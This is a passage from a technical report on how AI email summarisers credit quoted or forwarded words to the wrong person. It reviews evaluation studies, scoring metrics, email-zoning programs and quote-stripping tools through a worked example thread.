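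A summary may also have very little space to show who said what. In August 2024 AppleInsider reproduced an instruction from the macOS 15.1 beta that limited Apple's model to ten words when summarising messages. It is unclear whether the limit ever applied to Mail. "Omar cancelled Thursday's review; budget must wait for the audit" is exactly ten words and names the right person, but it leaves no room to include Priya's question or to explain that Dana only passed the message on.

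Gmail can turn a mistake in a summary into a reminder. If a thread mentions a task for the reader with a due date, Google's overview lets the reader set a reminder, which appears at the top of the inbox on that date and stays for four days unless dismissed. If the overview attributed someone else's promise to the reader, clicking "Remind me" would preserve the error even after the reader had forgotten the summary. Google doesn't report this happening, and the reader can catch the error before clicking.

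Microsoft says that Copilot, its AI assistant, summarises individual messages in Outlook in roughly one sentence each. This matters most for forwards. Priya's mailbox has Omar's email and her own reply as separate messages, so each can get its own sentence. Lee has only Dana's forward, so a single sentence would have to cover three people's words. Microsoft also says people commonly use the feature to find out what decisions people have made and what actions others on the thread have suggested, and both uses depend on the summary naming the right person.

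None of these help pages explains whether the program removes quoted text, labels it or passes it to the model unchanged. Robinson (2024), in *[Writing Tools] Quoted text in emails is rewritten*, reported that a different Apple feature, its rewriting tool, was changing the quoted part of emails, which it should have left alone. Apple's developers committed a fix three days later. This bug report is not evidence of how Apple prepares an email for summarising.

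### Citing an email and citing a passage

Outlook's numbered citations link to the corresponding email in the thread, which helps a reader find the source in a long conversation. But that email can contain the summarized words as quoted or forwarded text that its sender didn't write.

Suppose Outlook gave Lee the incorrect summary "Dana cancelled Thursday's review", with a citation. Lee clicks the citation and opens an email from Dana that contains the sentence "I have to cancel Thursday's review", which seems to confirm the summary. But Dana was quoting Omar. Only the line "On Monday, Omar wrote:" shows this, and Lee has no particular reason to look for it.

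The problem remains even when every message is available. Dana's mailbox contains all three emails, and the cancellation appears in each. A citation to any of them would lead to the words, but only a citation to Monday's email would show them under their author's name. In the iGPT test, Mistral Large 3's citation of message 21 led to the words but didn't show them under their author's name.

The same thing can happen without any quoted text. In emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn’t Hallucinate Flight Changes*, a Gmail card showed a flight leaving at 1:15 PM, with 3:20 PM struck through as if it were the old departure time. The airline hadn't changed anything. Gmail had combined the outbound and return flights from one booking email. A link to that email would have led to both times, so it might have seemed to confirm the change. The author wants one click to lead to the exact source, where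 a traveller could see that 3:20 belonged to the return flight.

Microsoft already offers something closer to this in a specialised product. According to Microsoft's *Summarize emails with finance agents*, each bullet point in a summary has a reference showing where the information appears in the email body. In Dana's forward, such a reference would take Lee to Omar's sentence, just below the attribution line, which is much more helpful than a link to the top of the email. In a long quotation, though, the attribution line may be several screens up, and in an inline reply the nearest name may belong to someone else.

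A citation could avoid this by showing the passage together with its author and the email that contains it:

```
Summary:  Omar cancelled Thursday's review.
Passage:  "I have to cancel Thursday's review."
Author:   Omar, Monday (named in the quoted text)
Found in: Dana's forward to Lee, Wednesday
```

If the summary had named Dana instead, Lee would see the conflict with the author line without opening the email. Showing the passage would also expose conditions the summary left out. A summary that Omar "refused the budget" would appear directly above "I won't approve the budget before the audit". The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I don’t use AI to write my emails* already goes back to the original messages for exact quotes, firm deadlines and final decisions, partly because a summary can turn a disagreement into a consensus.

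The author line is accurate only if the software identifies the author correctly. If a program took the name from the outer email's From header, Dana would appear in both the summary and the citation, and the agreement between them would make the error more convincing. The note "named in the quoted text" also matters, because Lee doesn't have Omar's original email and Dana could have edited the copy. If the original is in the reader's mailbox, the citation should link to it instead of the quoted copy.

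## The EmailSum study and the measurement of wrong-speaker errors

User complaints show that summaries go wrong, but finding out how often they name the wrong person requires comparing many summaries with their source threads. *EMAILSUM* (Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison with models that are now long out of date. It found that confusing the sender with the receiver was one of two frequent mistakes, but it didn't report a count, and its emails probably contained little quoted text. The study is good evidence that models can make this kind of mistake, but it can't show how often quoted text causes it. Later work on debates and chats offers better ways to detect a wrong speaker, though the evidence for email is indirect.

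### How the study worked

Zhang and colleagues took their emails from Avocado, a collection from 279 accounts at a defunct technology company. Avocado doesn't record which emails belong to the same thread, so they grouped messages by subject line, ignoring "Re:" and "Fwd:", and sorted each group by time. They kept threads of 3 to 10 emails, each under 200 words, and shortened people's names to first names. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote two summaries of each thread, one under 30 words and one under 100. After the researchers discarded poor work, 2,549 threads remained. The average thread had 4.5 emails and 233 words, so it was far easier to follow than the sales thread in the iGPT test.

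The main model was a 220-million-parameter version of T5, an early language model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 1,800 of the threads and their human summaries. They also tried self-training, in which T5 summarised threads that had no human summary and then trained on those summaries as well as the human ones.

Three people then rated each of 100 short and 100 long summaries from the self-trained models. They scored salience (whether the summary picks out the important points) and faithfulness (whether it is true to the thread) from 1 to 5. Faithfulness averaged 4.04 for the short summaries and 4.29 for the long ones.

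### Nilesh, Diana and the patch installer

In the paper's example of a role error, Nilesh writes that he has tested a patch installer and it works. Diana replies that it looks good and that she has verified that two fixes from build 382 are in it. Nilesh then writes to a third colleague, Wilhan. The model's summary begins, "Nilesh tells Diana that the 2 fixes in 382 are in the patch installer." This attributes Diana's check to Nilesh and presents her as the person being told. If a fix later proved to be missing, a manager who had read only the summary would ask Nilesh about it instead of Diana.

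Another example is closer to Dana's forward. Om sends round the minutes of a meeting, which record that Nihar mentioned spending about three weeks on redefining "the language". The summary reads, "Om tells Nihar that he spent 3 weeks redefining the language." The model presented Nihar's statement, which Om was passing on, as something Om was telling Nihar. Software that finds quoted text would not have detected the statement, because Om had put it in his own words.

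Both summaries received an average of 3.3 for faithfulness. A score of 1 meant that every sentence was wrong or invented and 5 meant that every point was true, so a summary with one false statement among several true ones could still score well. The averages therefore don't show that wrong names were rare. Agreement between raters was only slight to fair, although it improved when Zhang and colleagues merged the five marks into three. The raters gave full marks for faithfulness to a summary that called Mahesh "Mahesesh" and Amitabh "Amibh".

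### Sender names and quoted text in the input

Most of the emails Zhang and colleagues print begin with the sender's first name and a colon. In the installer thread, Diana's name was only one short sentence away from the statement the model attributed to Nilesh.

The printed inputs don't list the recipients, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers saw "from" and "to" on every email. The model therefore had to infer the addressee from greetings such as "Wilhan,". The missing recipients might explain why the model made Diana the listener, but not why it made Nilesh the speaker.

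The paper doesn't mention quoted text when it describes how the researchers prepared the threads. In one thread it prints, Dan answers a colleague's questions with "Alex, Thanks for the feedback, please see my comments below:" and the email ends there. The researchers mark their cuts elsewhere with three dots, but there are none here. Dan had probably written his comments between the lines of Alex's email, and software had removed them along with the quotation before the thread reached the model. This is only one reply, so it doesn't show how quoted text was handled across all 2,549 threads.

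In that thread, the two replies are printed without sender labels, yet the summary correctly says that Alex asked questions and Dan thanked him. If the labels were also missing from the model's input, the greetings and Alex's sign-off were enough for it to tell who wrote each reply. The model still made an error about Diana, even though her email had a label.

This matters for any defence that relies on cleaning up the thread. T5 received roughly what good parsing software aims to produce: separate emails, in order, most with a name attached. It still mixed up who said what. Better parsing would stop a program from labelling Omar's words with Dana's name, but a model can still write the wrong name after reading the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done this in the iGPT test when it attributed Priya's new message to James, although it was working from raw email.

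A model that misspells names given in its input is a poor guide to current systems, which may make far fewer role errors on clean input. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of T5 that read the whole thread and also processed each email as a separate unit. Its automatic scores barely changed, but the human raters didn't assess its summaries, so we don't know whether it mixed up the people in a thread less often.

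### Why word-overlap scores miss a wrong name

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers usually score summaries automatically. The most common family of scores, ROUGE, measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The usual form, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in the summary + items in the reference)

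Suppose the reference summary for the invented thread is "Omar cancelled Thursday's review and will not approve the budget before the audit." It has 13 words and 12 pairs of adjacent words. If a model writes "Dana" instead of "Omar", 12 of the 13 words still match, so ROUGE-1 is 24/26, or 0.92. The change breaks only one pair, "Omar cancelled", so ROUGE-2 is 22/24, also 0.92.

Another model might write, "Omar called off Thursday's review and will only approve the budget after the audit." This summary is correct, but it shares only 10 words and 6 word pairs with the reference.

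| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Dana" in place of "Omar" | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "not" left out, so Omar will approve the budget first | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Correct, in different words | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Both scores rank the two false summaries above the correct one.

Swapping two people's names can lower the score even less. If the reference is "Omar cancelled the review. Priya asked about the room" and the model swaps the names, the two texts contain the same words. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it is a perfect 1.00. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.63 because the swap breaks three of the eight pairs of adjacent words.

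A single wrong name lowers ROUGE-1 less in longer summaries. The long human summaries in EmailSum average 68.5 words, so a model that matched one of them except for a name would lose about 1.5 points out of 100. Making that error in half the summaries would lower its average by about 0.7. Self-training raised ROUGE-1 on long summaries by about the same amount, from 43.81 to 44.56. Zhang and colleagues found that gain statistically significant, but their raters preferred the model without self-training by 140 judgements to 125, with 24 ties.

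EmailSum also checked whether automatic scores agreed with the raters. The highest correlation was 0.14, between ROUGE-1 and the raters' preferences on overall quality for short summaries, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Its p-value was 0.16, so chance alone would produce a correlation that large about one time in six. For long summaries, the correlations were close to zero or negative. Since the raters often disagreed with each other, no score could have matched them closely. The result gives reason to distrust the scores in general, but the test didn't measure wrong names separately.

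### Scoring each speaker separately

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues also used, was meant to score paraphrases more fairly. It uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers and matches words with similar meanings, so "called off" can count towards "cancelled". But one person's name can also partly match another's.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) demonstrates the problem with an invented debate about office spending. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The paper scores four summaries of this debate in the usual way and then with its own method, which scores each speaker separately.

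| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The usual scores rank the paraphrase last, below a summary that has John opposing his own doughnuts.

In the speaker-by-speaker method, a second language model receives only the summary and extracts the views it attributes to John. BERTScore then compares those views with what John actually said. The method repeats this for Paul and Ringo and averages the scores. If the summary has swapped John's and Paul's opinions, the second model extracts Paul's view as John's, and it matches John's actual words poorly.

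This puts the four summaries in a sensible order, but only narrowly. The paraphrase scores 0.06 above the reversal and 0.21 below the faithful summary, so a cut-off strict enough to reject summaries that name the wrong speaker could easily reject good paraphrases too. The reversal and the omission also score almost the same, although leaving Priya out is much less serious than saying that Dana cancelled the meeting. Cunningham and colleagues separate these errors by splitting BERTScore into recall, which measures how much of a speaker's contribution the summary keeps, and precision, which measures how much of what it attributes to them matches what they said. Omissions should lower recall, and false attributions should lower precision.

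Three expert annotators checked the extraction step for 30 speakers and judged it accurate 96% of the time, so it seems reliable. Cunningham and colleagues then applied the method to 2,000 summaries that five models generated from European Parliament debates. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, omitted many speakers from the middle of debates, and telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't significantly reduce the effect of speaking order. These results measure how well summaries represent each speaker, not how often they credit words to the wrong one.

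In the invented email thread, the method would catch the error in "Dana cancelled the review", because Dana herself wrote only "See below. Works for me." But the method needs a correct record of who wrote what, and an email thread, unlike a parliamentary transcript, may not provide one. If the evaluator treated the whole body of Dana's forward as her own words, those words would include Omar's cancellation, and the false summary would match them well.

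### Wrong speakers in two-person chats

For *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues counted errors by hand. They define speaker misattribution as an error in which "the speakers are swapped/misreferenced". In their illustration, a person asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe and says it "sounds very yummy", but the faulty summary attributes that opinion to the assistant.

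Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarised 192 real chats of this kind, each between one person and one assistant. Two annotators checked every summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. They report that 24% of the summaries had at least one error involving speakers or turns. This figure apparently excludes missed turns, which alone affected 29.7%, but includes turns reported in the wrong order. Speaker misattribution therefore affected at most 24% of the summaries, and possibly far fewer.

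Even a small share of wrong-speaker errors would be notable, because the task is much easier than email. The chats had only two speakers, who took turns, and every turn was labelled. This supports the lesson from Diana's case, here with a much larger model, that a model can credit words to the wrong person even when the labels are correct. The error rate can't be applied to email, which has more people to confuse but also more clues, such as names and job roles.

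A summariser can also avoid naming the wrong person by naming nobody. "Thursday's review is cancelled" would avoid that error, but Lee still wouldn't know whom to ask. Ramnath and colleagues use a separate category, viewpoint distortion, for summaries that present a speaker's statement as fact, and they found it in 20.8% of the summaries they examined.

They then tested whether other language models could detect the errors. Each model received the chat, the summary, a definition of the error and some examples. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that a model flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing would score 50%.

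| Judge | Balanced accuracy on speaker misattribution |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.94% |
| GPT-5 | 70.84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.68% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.69% |

If 10 summaries in 100 name the wrong speaker, a judge that is 73% accurate on both faulty and sound summaries would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 90. Most of its warnings would be false alarms, so it could still help choose which summaries a person should check, but not correct them automatically. Newer models may be better judges, but these judges had correctly labelled chats to compare with. A judge that read a flattened email could misread it just as the summariser did.

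### EmailBench and the missing test

EmailBench, the September 2026 test of mailbox tasks, has no category for quoted text, and none of the tasks that Singh and colleagues describe seems to depend on it. In explaining how they generated the 65 artificial messages, they cover the sender, subject, time, importance and conversation, but don't mention adding quoted history to the replies. The three tasks they print in full involve calculating which senders' emails go unread, sorting messages into project folders by keyword, and triaging an inbox. A model could do all three without knowing who wrote a quoted passage, though one of the other 203 tasks might require it.

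The keyword task is to move every email that mentions "Raptor", "Dynegy" or "FERC" into the matching folder. In a real mailbox, a reply about lunch could contain "Raptor" only in the quoted text below it, and it's unclear from the instruction whether that reply belongs in the "Raptor" folder.

The grading would also need to change. Of the 258 automatic checks, 123 search for specific text in the answer. In the task about unread mail, one check searches for "lay" because Kenneth Lay belongs on the list, but the word "display" would also satisfy it. A check like this can confirm that an answer contains Omar's name, but not that the answer says he cancelled the review.

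The benchmark also uses a language model to judge each answer against a written marking guide. To verify what the tested model read, the judge gets at most 200 characters from the result of each action. The first 200 characters of Dana's flattened email end with "Omar wrote: I", which leaves out the cancellation. The judge could therefore tell that Dana was the wrong name only if the marking guide named Omar.

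## Programs trained to label the parts of an email

Email zoning programs label each line of an email by its function, such as new text, quoted text, header or signature. The labels can help a summariser, or anyone checking its work, tell who wrote each passage. Researchers have built such programs since at least 2004, and the best ones label 98 or 99% of lines correctly when the test emails resemble the training emails. The evidence is weaker for mail from other sources, and no published test appears to show whether the labels help a language model credit words to the right person. The main scores date from 2004 to 2021, so they show how the task developed but not what software can do today.

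### Why a label depends on the neighbouring lines

The program splits the body of the email into lines x₁ to xₙ and chooses a label yᵢ for each one. To train it, researchers label a few hundred emails by hand, and a learning algorithm finds which features of a line go with which label. For example, a ">" at the start suggests quoted text, and a phone number suggests a signature.

A single line often contains too little evidence for a program to label it. In the invented thread, one line of Priya's reply consists only of "Priya", which could be a greeting to her or her own name at the end of a message. The next line, "Office Manager, ext. 4410", shows that it is a signature.

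A program can use this evidence by counting features of the lines above and below as features of the line itself. It can also choose all the labels together, so that each has to fit the one before. A common method for this is the conditional random field, or CRF. In simplified form, it gives every possible sequence of labels a score and picks the highest:

score = Σ [ fit(xᵢ, yᵢ) + link(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ) ]

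"Fit" measures how well a label suits a line, and "link" measures how readily one label follows another. The program learns both from the training emails. Suppose the line "Priya" follows body text, and its fit is 1.0 for "greeting" and 0.6 for "signature". If the link from body text is −1.5 to a greeting and 0.5 to a signature, the totals are −0.5 for "greeting" and 1.1 for "signature". "Signature" has the higher total, and the job title on the next line adds to its lead.

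Carvalho and Cohen (2004), in *Learning to Extract Signature and Reply Lines from Email*, measured how much neighbouring lines help a program label a line. Their program, Jangada, labels each line as signature, reply (quoted text) or other. One algorithm they tried found 73% of signature lines using only each line's own features, and 95% when it also used features of the lines before and after. With those features included, switching to an algorithm that labels the whole sequence of lines made little further difference.

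### From newsgroup posts to office mail

Jangada's data consisted of 617 messages with 33,013 lines. Most came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old Usenet posts, and some from the researchers' own inboxes. Jangada labelled 98.91% of the lines correctly. It labelled about 2% of the quoted lines "other", a label that also covers the sender's own text.

Usenet users made the task easy because they marked quotations consistently. A rule that looks only for ">" at the start of a line found 71% of the quoted lines in this collection. Lampert, Dale and Paris (2009), in *Segmenting Email Message Text into Zones*, tried the same rule on office mail from Enron, where it found less than 10%. Outlook, the most common program used for these messages, often leaves quoted lines unmarked. The comparable figure for Usenet is 71%, not the 95% they cite, which is the share of all lines the rule got right,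 and most of those lines were not quotations.

Lampert and colleagues' program, Zebra, divides an email into nine zones. Three contain the sender's new words (main text, greeting and signoff), two contain replies and forwards, and the other four are signatures, disclaimers, advertising and notices about attachments. They trained and tested it on 7,922 non-blank lines from almost 400 Enron emails. It labelled 87.01% of lines correctly when sorting them into all nine zones, and 93.60% when it only had to separate the sender's text from everyone else's.

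In the nine-zone test, Zebra mistook 121 of 4,638 quoted or forwarded lines, or 2.6%, for the sender's main text. An error like this could make Dana appear to have cancelled the review. Even if Zebra made no errors, its labels could not show that Omar cancelled it, because everything Dana forwarded, including any replies and signatures inside it, belongs to a single "forward" zone. Priya's question and Omar's cancellation would get the same label.

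### Quagga on Dana's forward

Quagga, which Repke and Krestel presented in 2018, labels the whole chain instead of only the newest message. In its simpler version every line is either header or body. The five-zone version also separates greetings, signoffs and signatures from the rest of the body. It works in stages:

1. A convolutional network, which detects short patterns of characters, turns the first 100 characters of each line into a list of numbers. It learns the patterns from labelled lines, so nobody has to write out features by hand.
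2. A recurrent network goes through these lists from top to bottom and from bottom to top, so that the result for each line reflects what comes before and after it.
3. A CRF chooses the sequence of labels.
4. Software merges neighbouring lines with the same label into blocks, and pairs each header block with the body below it.

The labels show where a header is but not whose name is in it. QuaggaLib, a version for practical use described in Hasso Plattner Institute's *Email Structure*, also extracts details such as the sender from each header block. For Dana's forward, the correct result would be:

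| Lines | Label | Author of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| See below. Works for me. | Body | Dana, from the email's own From field |
| From: Priya (and the Sent, To and Subject lines) | Header | Start of Priya's message |
| Thanks. Could Dana use the room instead? | Body | Priya |
| Priya / Office Manager, ext. 4410 | Signature | Priya |
| On Monday, Omar wrote: | Header | Start of Omar's message |
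| I have to cancel Thursday's review. | Body | Omar |
| I won't approve the budget before the audit. | Body | Omar |

The table shows what Quagga should recover, not output from a run. A summariser given the last column along with the text would not have to work out from the layout that Omar cancelled the review.

Quagga can only do this while the line breaks are intact, so zoning has to come before flattening. Flattening turns Dana's email into one long line, which can receive only one label. The 100 characters that Quagga reads would end in Priya's subject line, well before "Omar wrote:".

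Inline replies are harder to label. Repke and Krestel treat quoted lines and the answers between them as a single block, so if Priya had replied inline, her question would be credited to Omar. They consider this harmless because inline replies mostly occur in mail with ">" marks, which simpler software can separate. Such software could separate the text in Priya's plain-text version, but not in an HTML reply that has lost its quote bars.

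Bevendorff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2020) object more broadly in *Crawling and Preprocessing Mailing Lists At Scale for Dialog Analysis*, arguing that nobody can reconstruct a conversation from Quagga's labels alone because Quagga learns to ignore quote marks. This is too strong a claim for Dana's forward, where the header blocks separate the three messages, but it is right about inline replies. Their program, Chipmunk, has a separate label for quoted lines. In Priya's plain-text inline reply, it should label the attribution line as a quotation marker, Omar's two sentences as quotations and the text between them as an ordinary paragraph, which must be hers. Where quotations contain older quotations, software can remove one layer of ">" and run Chipmunk again.

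Chipmunk uses 15 labels, including several for computer code and logs. Bevendorff and colleagues annotated 3,033 emails from public mailing lists. Chipmunk labelled 96% of lines correctly on the mailing-list emails and 88% on 300 Enron emails. The Enron emails were harder mainly because they had quoted header blocks with many lines of forwarding addresses. A program that misses such a block also misses the name in it. In doubtful cases, Chipmunk tends to choose "paragraph", which would make a quoted line look like the sender's own, but this happened to only 0.7% of quoted lines in the mailing-list emails.

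### Accuracy on mail from a different source

Repke and Krestel annotated 800 Enron emails and 500 from the mailing lists of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software. They then trained Quagga on one collection and tested it on the other to see how well it handled emails from a different source. Jardim, Rei and Almeida (2021) repeated the test with their own program, OKAPI, in *Multilingual Email Zoning*.

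| Training mail | Test mail | Quagga, 2 zones | Quagga, 5 zones | OKAPI, 2 zones | OKAPI, 5 zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Enron | 98% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Apache | Apache | 98% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Enron | Apache | 94% | 86% | 98% | 93% |
| Apache | Enron | 86% | 80% | 97% | 88% |

Quagga scored 4 to 13 points lower when it was trained on emails from a different source than the test emails. The lowest two-zone result, 86%, is less impressive than it looks, because most lines in an email are body text. Repke and Krestel's discussion of their training data implies that a program could score about 81% by labelling every line "body".

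That baseline also casts doubt on their comparison with Zebra. They rebuilt Zebra from a description and another group's code, and their version scored only 25% on Enron with two zones, far below the score for labeling every line "body". They blame the low score on Zebra classifying each line individually. A fault in the rebuilt version, or a poor match with the new labels, seems at least as likely, since Lampert and colleagues had reported 93.60% on a similar task.

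OKAPI transfers better to other languages, probably because it starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text in about 100 languages. XLM-RoBERTa turns each line into a list of numbers, and a small recurrent network and a CRF then assign the labels. Jardim and colleagues trained OKAPI on English mailing lists with Chipmunk's 15 labels and tested it on 625 emails in Portuguese, Spanish and French. It labelled 91%, 93% and 93% of lines correctly. Their two human annotators agreed on 92 to 96% of lines, so there was little room for a higher score.

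The overall figures don't show how often OKAPI missed the lines most likely to name the author of the text below them. It found 99% of quoted lines in all three languages, but only 55% of attribution lines and similar quotation markers in Portuguese. It found 77 to 78% of the lines in quoted header blocks in Portuguese and Spanish, and 58% in French. A program with these errors would often label the cancellation as quoted text, and so not Dana's, but fail to identify Omar as its author.

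A test at Microsoft suggests that transfer to present-day office mail can be much worse. In *ScopeIt*, Suryanarayanan, Patra and colleagues (2020) describe a program of the same name that selects the sentences about scheduling for an email assistant that schedules meetings. They also trained it to find signatures, using the newsgroup messages that Carvalho and Cohen had labelled. They then annotated 625 new emails (not the same 625 as OKAPI's) and compared ScopeIt with Jangada on both the newsgroup messages and the new emails.

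| Program | Recall on newsgroup posts | Recall on newly annotated emails |
|---|---|---|
| Jangada | 97.1% | 22.4% |
| ScopeIt | 99.9% | 88.4% |

Recall is the share of relevant items that a program finds. Suryanarayanan and colleagues say the drop in recall means that Jangada fails to find signatures and is therefore impractical for real use. If a program missed Priya's signature, a summariser could still mistake that signature for a label on Omar's words.

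The exact scores are less certain than the direction of the result. The paper divides the 625 emails into sets of 501, 62 and 62 and calls only the last a test set, so the scores may be based on just 62 emails. Its data table also lists 88% of the newsgroup training sentences as positive, although signatures make up only about a tenth of the lines in that collection, so "recall" may have been measured on the sentences that are not signatures. Under either meaning of recall, Jangada mislabeled most of the relevant sentences. The test did not cover quoted text, and Microsoft's researchers were comparing their own program with one from 16 years earlier.

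Jangada's age only partly explains its errors. Lampert and colleagues cite a test in which it labelled 64% of lines correctly on mail unlike its training data. When Repke and Krestel adapted it and retrained it on Enron emails, it reached 88% with two zones. An organisation would probably get much better results from such a program by first training it on some of its own labelled mail. The labelling need not take long, because Quagga's score fell by only about one point when Repke and Krestel cut its Enron training set from 500 emails to 50.

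### One wrong line in forty

An accuracy of 97% per line sounds high, but a summary depends on the whole email. Repke and Krestel's emails contained two messages on average, with about 20 lines each. If every line has a 97% chance of the right label and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 labels are right is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

Seven emails in ten would contain at least one wrong label. At 99% accuracy per line, about a third would. At 88%, Chipmunk's score on Enron, more than 99 in 100 would.

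Real errors are unlikely to be independent and probably cluster near the boundaries between zones. A line in the middle of a long quotation is easier to label than one at a boundary, because the lines above and below it have the same label. Lampert and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simple rule that located boundaries by looking for blank lines and rows of punctuation. It missed about 10% of them, all in places where two zones met without a gap. None of the studies reports how far wrong labels were from the nearest boundary, so the clustering is an inference.

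When errors cluster, more emails have no errors at all. If the 40 lines formed ten groups of four that were always right or wrong together, the chance of labeling every line correctly would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. But the remaining errors would tend to fall on the lines that show who wrote what.

Dana's forward has 15 lines, counting the blank ones, so a program that mislabels any one of them scores 93%. Labeling "Office Manager, ext. 4410" as ordinary body text leaves every passage with its correct author. But if the program labels "On Monday, Omar wrote:" as body text instead, nothing separates Omar's message from Priya's, and the program records that Priya cancelled the review and would not approve the budget.

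The second error could be worse than having no labels. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with mixed conversations, false speaker codes were worse than no speaker codes.

None of these studies reports the share of passages whose author the program identifies correctly, which would be a more useful score. Repke and Krestel come closest, saying without giving a figure that running Quagga first made it significantly easier to work out from header blocks who had written to whom.

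### Zoning with language models

Chatbots such as Claude and GPT could label the parts of an email from a written instruction, without special training. Limited searches in October 2026 found no published test comparing one with Jangada, Zebra, Quagga or OKAPI on email. Many people still use simpler methods. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) prepared Enron emails for a privacy experiment by deleting everything from the words "Original Message" onwards. langmail, a current tool that prepares email for language models, finds signatures using the "-- " delimiter and hand-written rules.

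Work on other kinds of text suggests how a language model might label the parts of an email. *BoundRL* (2025) includes an instruction for a model to divide a prompt into parts such as context, question and output format, and to give the first few words of each. This method doesn't depend on line breaks, so it might work even on flattened email. In Dana's forward, the model could mark new parts at "See below", "From: Priya" and "On Monday, Omar". In a long thread, though, replies may repeat the same opening words, so the software would need another way to tell the copies apart.

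*Wiki-Talkie* (2026) comes closer to the problem of authorship, using a language model to repair discussion threads in which several people's comments have run together. The model's instruction is to preserve the wording and to return an empty result if it can't determine the speakers or the boundaries with high confidence. The excerpted instruction doesn't show how often the model gets the speakers and boundaries right.

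The option to give no answer would be useful in email, because a CRF always assigns a label, even when the evidence is poor. If Priya had deleted "On Monday, Omar wrote:" from her reply, it would be better to leave the cancellation without an author than to name her. But an empty result for the whole thread would also discard Dana's comment and Priya's question, whose authors are clear. An email program could keep those names and mark only the cancellation as "author unknown".

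## Tools that delete quoted text before the model reads it

Quote stripping deletes the quoted text from an email so that only the latest sender's new words reach the model. It is a cruder defence than zoning, which keeps every line and labels it. If Omar's cancellation has been deleted from Priya's email, a summariser can't attribute it to her. Several quote-stripping tools have public code, which is strong evidence of what they delete. The evidence of how accurately they delete it is thin and comes from vendors, and no published test appears to show that models attribute statements to the right person more often after stripping.

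*Reply & Attachment Extraction*, a help page from AgentMail, which sells inboxes for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), gives two reasons for stripping quoted text. An agent that reads raw replies wastes processing on the same history at every turn, and it "can mistake an old quoted request for a new one". The second problem resembles Mistral Large 3's error in the iGPT test, where it cited David's email as the source of an old proposal by James. But AgentMail gives no test or example of this problem, so the second reason remains a vendor's claim.

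### Where the tools cut

The tools differ in detail, but the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a version of the body. Many emails carry the same text twice, once as HTML and once as plain text.
2. Look for the start of the quotation. In HTML this may be a container such as "blockquote". In plain text it may be a ">", an attribution line or a quoted header block.
3. Delete the quotation. The simplest programs delete everything from the first mark to the end of the email.
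4. Remove the signature block, and often lines such as "Sent from my iPhone" as well.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, uses a small library called email_reply_parser to display comments that people post by replying to an email, as GitHub's *Email Reply Parser* explains. The library relies on rules and reads only plain text. Its code, in Debian's *email_reply_parser.rb*, works from the bottom of the email to the top, hiding quotations and signatures until it reaches the first block of new text. It keeps that block and everything above it, because a quotation higher up may contain the question that the new text answers.

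Talon, which the email service Mailgun released in 2014, has separate functions for HTML and plain text. It is the only one of these tools known to use a trained classifier, which it uses only for signatures. According to Mailgun's *Open sourcing our email signature parsing library*, Talon handles everything else with rules and checks that Mailgun's staff developed from support tickets and common message formats.

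In Microsoft Graph, the interface through which other programs read Outlook mail, the mail server separates new text from quoted text. A program has to request the uniqueBody property by name, which Microsoft defines as the part of the body that is "unique to the current message". Microsoft doesn't explain how the server finds that part, but an answer reproduced in coderapp's *How to properly respond to an email using the Outlook REST API* suggests that it relies on the format of the quotation. When a program requests a draft reply, the server writes the quoted header block itself, and it "can usually determine" which text is new if the program adds that text above the block. The person asking had built the quotation by hand, and uniqueBody returned the old text along with the new.

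langmail also relies on rules. Version 0.8.0 searches the text for nine patterns, including "On [date], [name] wrote:" and a "From:" line followed by a "Sent:" line, and cuts at the earliest match. Its default mode, latest-only, gives the model only what is left after the cut. (Another mode keeps the earlier messages as a transcript.)

### The example thread after stripping

The results below come from following the two sets of published rules by hand, not from running the programs. They assume plain-text emails with a ">" before each of Omar's sentences. Dana's forward appears in two versions because some mail programs introduce forwarded text with a From and Sent block, as in the original example, and others use a dashed line that says "Forwarded message".

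| Email | What langmail 0.8.0's quote rules leave | What GitHub's parser leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's reply | Her question and signature | Her question and signature |
| Dana's forward, with From and Sent lines | "See below. Works for me." | Dana's note, then Priya's header block, question and signature |
| Dana's forward, with a dashed line | Dana's note, then Priya's header block, question and signature | "See below. Works for me." |
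| Priya's inline reply | "On Monday, Omar wrote:" | The attribution line, Omar's first sentence and Priya's question |

Priya's reply comes out right. Her signature has no "-- " above it, so GitHub's parser leaves it in, and langmail could remove it only with one of its other rules. Leaving the signature in does no harm, because Omar's words no longer follow it.

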